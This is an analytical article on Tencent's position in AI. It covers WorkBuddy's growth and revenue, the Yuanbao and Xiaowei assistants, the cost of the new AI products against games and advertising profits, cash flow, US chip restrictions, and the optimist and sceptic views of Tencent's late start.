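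ByteDance is close behind. According to a headline beside 财新's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026), Tencent's WorkBuddy had 10 million daily users and ByteDance's Doubao office assistant had 8 million. WorkBuddy had been on the market for eight months and ByteDance's product for only three. Given that growth, Tencent's lead is small, although ByteDance had an easier start because many office workers had already tried an agent by the time its product launched.

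Tencent based its figure of $500 million a year for WorkBuddy on a single week's revenue. Lau compared that figure with the revenue of Tencent Meeting, a seven-year-old video conferencing service that earns less than half as much. 卫夕指北 points out that that week fell around the launch of Hy4 and the end of a free offer on 15 November. One week is too short to show whether customers were rushing to buy tokens or had only begun to pay.

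At 100 trillion tokens a day, $500 million a year means Tencent earns only about 1.4 cents per million tokens. Hy4's list price for cached input, the cheapest kind, is 4.2 cents per million tokens, while flash's is 0.3 cents. So Tencent must be giving away much of WorkBuddy's work or doing most of it with very cheap models. Either way, it has plenty of usage to charge for if customers are willing to pay more.

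The average per user is $50 a year, but spending is probably very uneven, because Lau spoke of customers who spend up to 40,000 yuan a month on tokens. About 7,000 customers at that level would bring in the entire $500 million. If WorkBuddy's revenue depends on a few thousand heavy users, ByteDance could hurt it by winning over those users alone.

Lau also explained why Tencent now believes in a market it used to avoid. Chinese companies were notorious for copying office software without paying, but they can't copy an AI service that runs on the seller's servers. Lau compared this with online games, which ended the kind of piracy that had plagued boxed games and then made money by selling items to players who wanted to spend more. The comparison is persuasive coming from the world's largest game publisher. But Hy4 has open weights that anyone may copy, so Lau's argument works only because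 WorkBuddy is much more than the model.

In October, Tencent counted 9 billion task requests in WorkBuddy's first seven months. Tong called openness the product's advantage and said the contest in office AI had only begun. He has a point about openness, because a customer who prefers DeepSeek to Hy4 can change the model and keep WorkBuddy. But that choice also makes WorkBuddy's success weaker evidence for Hy4 than it looks, since Tencent has not said how much of the work its own models do.

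### Yuanbao, Xiaowei and WeChat

Tencent has done worse with consumers. Lau admitted on the November earnings call that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company expected. Tencent has sharply cut spending on the chatbot and now also offers its search technology as a service. The highlights of the third-quarter results include WorkBuddy's daily user count but not Yuanbao's, possibly because Yuanbao's is less impressive.

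Tencent faces strong competition. Chinese media reported in December 2025 that ByteDance's Doubao app had passed 100 million daily users, and a month later Alibaba announced 100 million monthly users for its Qwen app. Both have probably grown since. People aren't tied to a chatbot by their friends, so Yuanbao could in theory still win users from Doubao and Qwen, but Tencent evidently no longer thinks that is worth the advertising.

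Tencent's hopes now rest on Xiaowei, its agent inside WeChat. Lau had already described the idea in May 2025, according to NBC DFW's *Tencent bets on 1.4 billion user WeChat empire to get ahead*. He said a general agent built on Yuanbao would be "not much different" from those of competitors. An agent inside WeChat would differ because it could use the app's messages, articles, payments and mini programs, which are small apps that run within WeChat for tasks such as booking flights and paying electricity bills.

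Suppose six colleagues in a WeChat group want to have dinner near the office, and one of them asks an AI assistant to arrange it. An ordinary chatbot can suggest a restaurant. With permission, an assistant in WeChat could also check the chat to see who is vegetarian, book a table through the restaurant's mini program, pay the deposit and post the address in the group. ByteDance and Alibaba could build most of the same steps, but not into the chat where people make their plans.

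Tencent is still testing Xiaowei, which had 30 million daily users in November, about 2% of WeChat's 1.449 billion monthly accounts. Because Tencent decides how many people see the assistant, that number mostly reflects how far the test has spread. The share of people who still use Xiaowei after a month would be much more informative, but Tencent has not published it.

Cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Management said that even with all of WeChat's users, Xiaowei would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did earlier this year, because it runs on a cheap model made for the purpose. But that model is not Hy4, so WeChat's reach does not directly improve Tencent's standing as an open-weight developer, and Xiaowei could become the most popular assistant in China even if Hy4's successors fall in the rankings.

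A lack of trust could also limit Xiaowei. People talk to their families and doctors on WeChat, and an assistant is most useful when it can see those conversations. A single embarrassing mistake, such as sending a message to the wrong group, would do more damage in WeChat than in a separate chatbot. That gives Tencent a good reason to move slowly, even though critics complain that it is slow.

### What games and advertising can pay for

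Tencent told investors in March that rising profits from its existing businesses should cover the extra cost of new AI products. By the third quarter, the rise in those profits no longer covered that cost. The table shows adjusted operating profit with and without the new AI products, which are mainly Hy, Yuanbao, WorkBuddy, CodeBuddy and Xiaowei. The approximate values are calculated from the growth rates in Tencent's results.

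| Quarter | Adjusted operating profit, billion yuan | Without new AI products | Cost of new AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 72.6 | About 77 | About 4.5 |
| April to June 2026 | 75.6 | About 86 | About 10 |
| July to September 2026 | 68.1 | 83.3 | 15.2 |

Within a year, the older businesses' quarterly profit rose by about 6 billion yuan, while the quarterly cost of the new products rose by almost 11 billion. If that cost keeps growing by 5 billion yuan a quarter, it will reach 30 billion by the second quarter of 2027, more than a third of what the older businesses earn. The cuts to Yuanbao and the new income from WorkBuddy should slow this growth. So far, WorkBuddy's revenue is small compared with the losses. At its recent pace it brings in a little over 0.8 billion yuan a quarter, and the 15.2 billion yuan loss is already net of all such income.

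The older businesses are in decent health. Games revenue in mainland China rose by 11%, and two fairly new shooting games set records for daily players, according to 张 (2026), *腾讯游戏第三季度收入665亿元、国际游戏收入同比下滑9%，管理层称“AI现阶段无法支撑游戏全流程开发”*. International games revenue fell by 9%, or 4% at constant exchange rates. Much of the fall reflects the comparison with an unusually good quarter a year earlier, when several games from Tencent's Finnish studio Supercell became popular on social media.

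AI helps these businesses, but less than Tencent's talk of a new era suggests. Advertising revenue rose by 19%, partly because better models choose which ads to show to whom. But the gross margin on advertising fell from 57% to 52%, and Tencent names the cost of running AI as one reason. Players make heavy use of an AI companion in Honor of Kings, but management said that AI cannot yet carry a game through its whole development, 张 reports.

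Tencent's cash figures look worse than its profits. Its operations brought in only 2.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, according to 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026), while it paid 65.1 billion for capital investment, 4.6 billion for media content and 2.0 billion for leases. That left free cash flow at minus 69.1 billion yuan. It had been plus 58.5 billion a year earlier, according to Jiemian.

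Most of the swing in free cash flow came from paying for computing power in advance. These prepayments came to about 86 billion yuan. Without them, free cash flow would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan, still less than a third of the previous year's figure. The prepayments count as operating costs, not capital spending, so the quarter's 81.4 billion yuan of capital spending covers only part of what Tencent is committing to AI.

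At the end of September Tencent owed 13.7 billion yuan more than it held in cash, its first net debt in a long while. In June it had net cash of 58.2 billion yuan. The company earns enough to cover the net debt in about two weeks, before interest, tax and depreciation. DoNews' *腾讯Q3营收同比增长8%，加速推进AI化变革* (2026) adds that Tencent's investments in other companies are worth hundreds of billions of yuan. Tencent has already reduced its share buybacks to about HK$7 billion, which disappoints shareholders but is hardly a sign of distress.

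Tencent can therefore pay for several more years of this spending. James Mitchell told analysts that cash spending on equipment had peaked and would stay near that level through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. Lau expects things to look much better from 2028. The purchases will reduce profits for longer than they reduce cash flow, because Tencent spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life. If it writes off this year's 166 billion yuan over five years, the charge for that alone will be more than 8 billion yuan a quarter until about 2031. Depreciation of property and equipment has already risen from 7.3 to 12.0 billion yuan a quarter.

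Tencent no longer spends more cautiously than its rivals. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in AI and cloud computing over three years, or about 127 billion a year. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned to spend about 160 billion in 2026. Tencent spent more than either annual amount in nine months. Alibaba and ByteDance may well have raised their plans since, and ByteDance has no public shareholders to object to a bad quarter.

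### Staff

Tencent employs 114,848 people, according to Morningstar, but that includes game designers, advertising sales teams and customer support, so the total is almost useless for judging the strength of the few hundred researchers a language model depends on. Research and development spending is more informative. It rose 42% from a year earlier to 32.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, while other administrative expenses rose only 2%. Part of the increase pays for computers, so it doesn't mean Tencent has hired 42% more researchers.

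The mood is tense for everyone else. At Tencent's 28th-anniversary meeting in November, Ma called AI a matter of life and death and asked every business to start over for the age of AI. Rumours of layoffs followed. TechNode's *Tencent publishes all-hands notes urging teams to rebuild their businesses around AI* (2026) reported that the company then published notes from the meeting. The notes may have calmed some people, but a demand to rebuild everything around AI is unlikely to reassure staff whose work an agent could do.

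A big company can change quickly under that kind of pressure, but it can also waste a lot of effort. If every department has to show an AI project, many will build assistants nobody asked for. WorkBuddy, by contrast, came from a small team that got little attention from top management and had almost lost its budget.

### Chips and American rules

Tencent can't get everything it needs by spending more. Two days before the November earnings call, the American government restricted how much computing power data centres outside China may supply to Chinese companies. According to 卫夕指北, the limit is 12 million TPP (total processing performance). TPP is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 has nearly 16,000 TPP, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

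That is very little for training a large model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Tencent has not said how many tokens it used for Hy4. If it used 30 trillion, a plausible number for a model of this kind, training took about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take 760 H100s running at 40% of their top speed about eleven months, which is longer than Tencent took to release four versions of Hy.

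If the limit covers everything that one company rents abroad, Tencent can no longer train its best models there. Caixin reported in a headline that American rules on exports to South-East Asia and Brazil had blocked the route by which Chinese companies rented chips overseas. Some of Tencent's computing contracts fell through as a result, which may be why Mitchell said that Tencent could get part of its prepayments back in some quarters.

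The shortage mainly affects training, and Tencent has warned that its next model may take longer. The finished flash model can run entirely on Chinese chips, so WorkBuddy's customers should notice nothing for now. Lau believes Chinese suppliers will catch up in the long run, but he said that until then, computing power holds back every Chinese developer.

The delay comes at a bad moment because Tencent wants its next model to be much larger. Doubling both the active parameters and the text would quadruple the operations needed for training. Tencent can offset some of this with better methods, and Lau said efficiency was improving quickly from year to year. The team also pointed to efficiency when a developer on Reddit asked about the chip shortage. That's a reasonable answer, but Tencent's Chinese competitors are working on efficiency too, and so are American companies with far more chips.

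Wang Huixing, the technology chief of Tencent's cloud business, has said that a developer that goes two months without a new version may no longer be at the front. Tencent has released new versions at about that pace this year, but it has just given investors a warning that, by Wang's rule, means it may fall behind.

Tencent's investments could also help it obtain chips. *Moonshot, DeepSeek and chips* (Deng, 2026) lists the Chinese chip designer Enflame among Tencent's holdings, along with Moonshot and DeepSeek. However, a stake in Enflame does not guarantee supply, because Enflame and its competitors depend on the few Chinese factories that can make advanced processors, and other AI companies want those factories' output too.

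In January 2025 the US Defense Department also put Tencent on a list of companies that it says work with China's military. Tencent called the listing a mistake. Since June 2026 the department has been barred from signing contracts with companies on the list. The listing doesn't stop an American bank from downloading Hy4, but the bank's lawyers might prefer a model from a company that isn't on the list, especially if the bank works for the government.

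In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. This matters to Tencent because it owns shares in DeepSeek and Moonshot, and because WorkBuddy runs other developers' models. If American measures slowed those developers, Tencent would have fewer good models to offer alongside its own, though Hy would face weaker competition at home.

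### Why Tencent could afford to be late

Yao Shunyu made the best-known version of the optimistic case in June, when he answered critics by calling AI "a long-term game". Zheng and Liao reported that he also said the second half of the race was, in some ways, only just beginning. He was arguing against the urgency of some people in Silicon Valley, who believed that AI would take everyone's jobs within two years. He also said that ChatGPT and Claude Code won't be the only super apps, because new opportunities will inevitably emerge (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*).

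The argument depends on the assumption that being first with a model gives a company no lasting hold over the market. Chinese developers provide good evidence for this, since their best models are within a few points of each other and overtake one another every few weeks. When models are that similar, customers choose by price and by how well the product connects to their files, colleagues and payments, and Tencent owns more of those connections than any other company in China.

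WorkBuddy is the optimists' best example. It launched in March, when Tencent had a poor reputation in AI. Eight months later it had 10 million daily users and had helped raise cloud growth from 21% to 35% in one quarter. Customers adopted it even though Tencent didn't have China's best model, because they could start with other developers' models and switch to Hy4 when it came out.

Tencent can also survive mistakes that would bankrupt a start-up. Its older businesses made 83.3 billion yuan in adjusted operating profit in the third quarter, more than five times what the new AI products cost, and Tencent has absorbed Yuanbao's disappointing results. If DeepSeek or Moonshot ends up with the best model, Tencent profits as a shareholder and can sell access to the model through WorkBuddy. The American restrictions also hit Tencent's Chinese rivals, so Chinese companies may fall further behind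 the American frontier while their ranking within China stays the same.

Hy's progress also supports the case. Lau said that before the Hy models came out, people inside Tencent were not sure they could build a valuable model at all. Less than a year after the company rebuilt its training systems, Hy4 was among the leading open-weight models in outside tests, so an optimist would say the team has already done the hardest part.

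### Why lateness may still cost it

Sceptics can also cite WorkBuddy. If a newcomer can gain 10 million daily users in eight months, another can take them away, and ByteDance reached 8 million in three months. Tencent's rivals can play Yao's long game too. ByteDance has the larger consumer app, strong models of its own and a record of turning people's attention into regular use, which is how it built TikTok.

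Tencent owns China's most popular app, WeChat, and has a huge advertising budget, but its Yuanbao assistant still failed to catch Doubao. Tencent argues that Xiaowei is different because it works inside WeChat, and that may be right. But all the evidence so far comes from a test with 30 million people whom Tencent chose and from executives' descriptions of what the assistant will do.

The sceptics' strongest evidence is financial. Total revenue of 207.3 billion yuan missed analysts' forecasts of 210.2 billion. Adjusted operating profit fell by 6% because the cost of the new AI products more than tripled from a year earlier. Asked when users, revenue and profit would follow, Lau said nobody knew. In August Tencent could still describe AI as a drag on growth, but by November AI had turned that growth into decline and management was asking shareholders to wait until 2028.

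The field may look completely different by 2028. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* reported in October that Xiaomi, Meituan and the game company miHoYo have started to build their own language models. Each new developer that publishes its weights pushes down the price Tencent can charge for access to Hy. Alibaba's Qwen 4 Max has already passed Hy4 on one outside index.

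Optimists and sceptics can both cite correct figures, because the optimists mostly measure use and the sceptics measure what that use costs. Tencent has shown it can attract use, often with free offers and low prices. Its profits can cover the cost for years, so running out of money is a smaller near-term danger than spending it and remaining in the middle of the field.

The sceptics' case looks strongest on the model itself. Tencent can sell office software without a leading model and use a cheap one throughout WeChat, but it cannot stay among the best open-weight developers with last year's model. At its usual pace, the next major version of Hy would be due in early January 2027, though Lau has already said that it may take longer. A delay of a few weeks would mean little. But if Tencent still hasn't released the larger model by the summer, and Alibaba and DeepSeek have released new ones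 under the same restrictions, it will no longer be able to blame the chip shortage alone.
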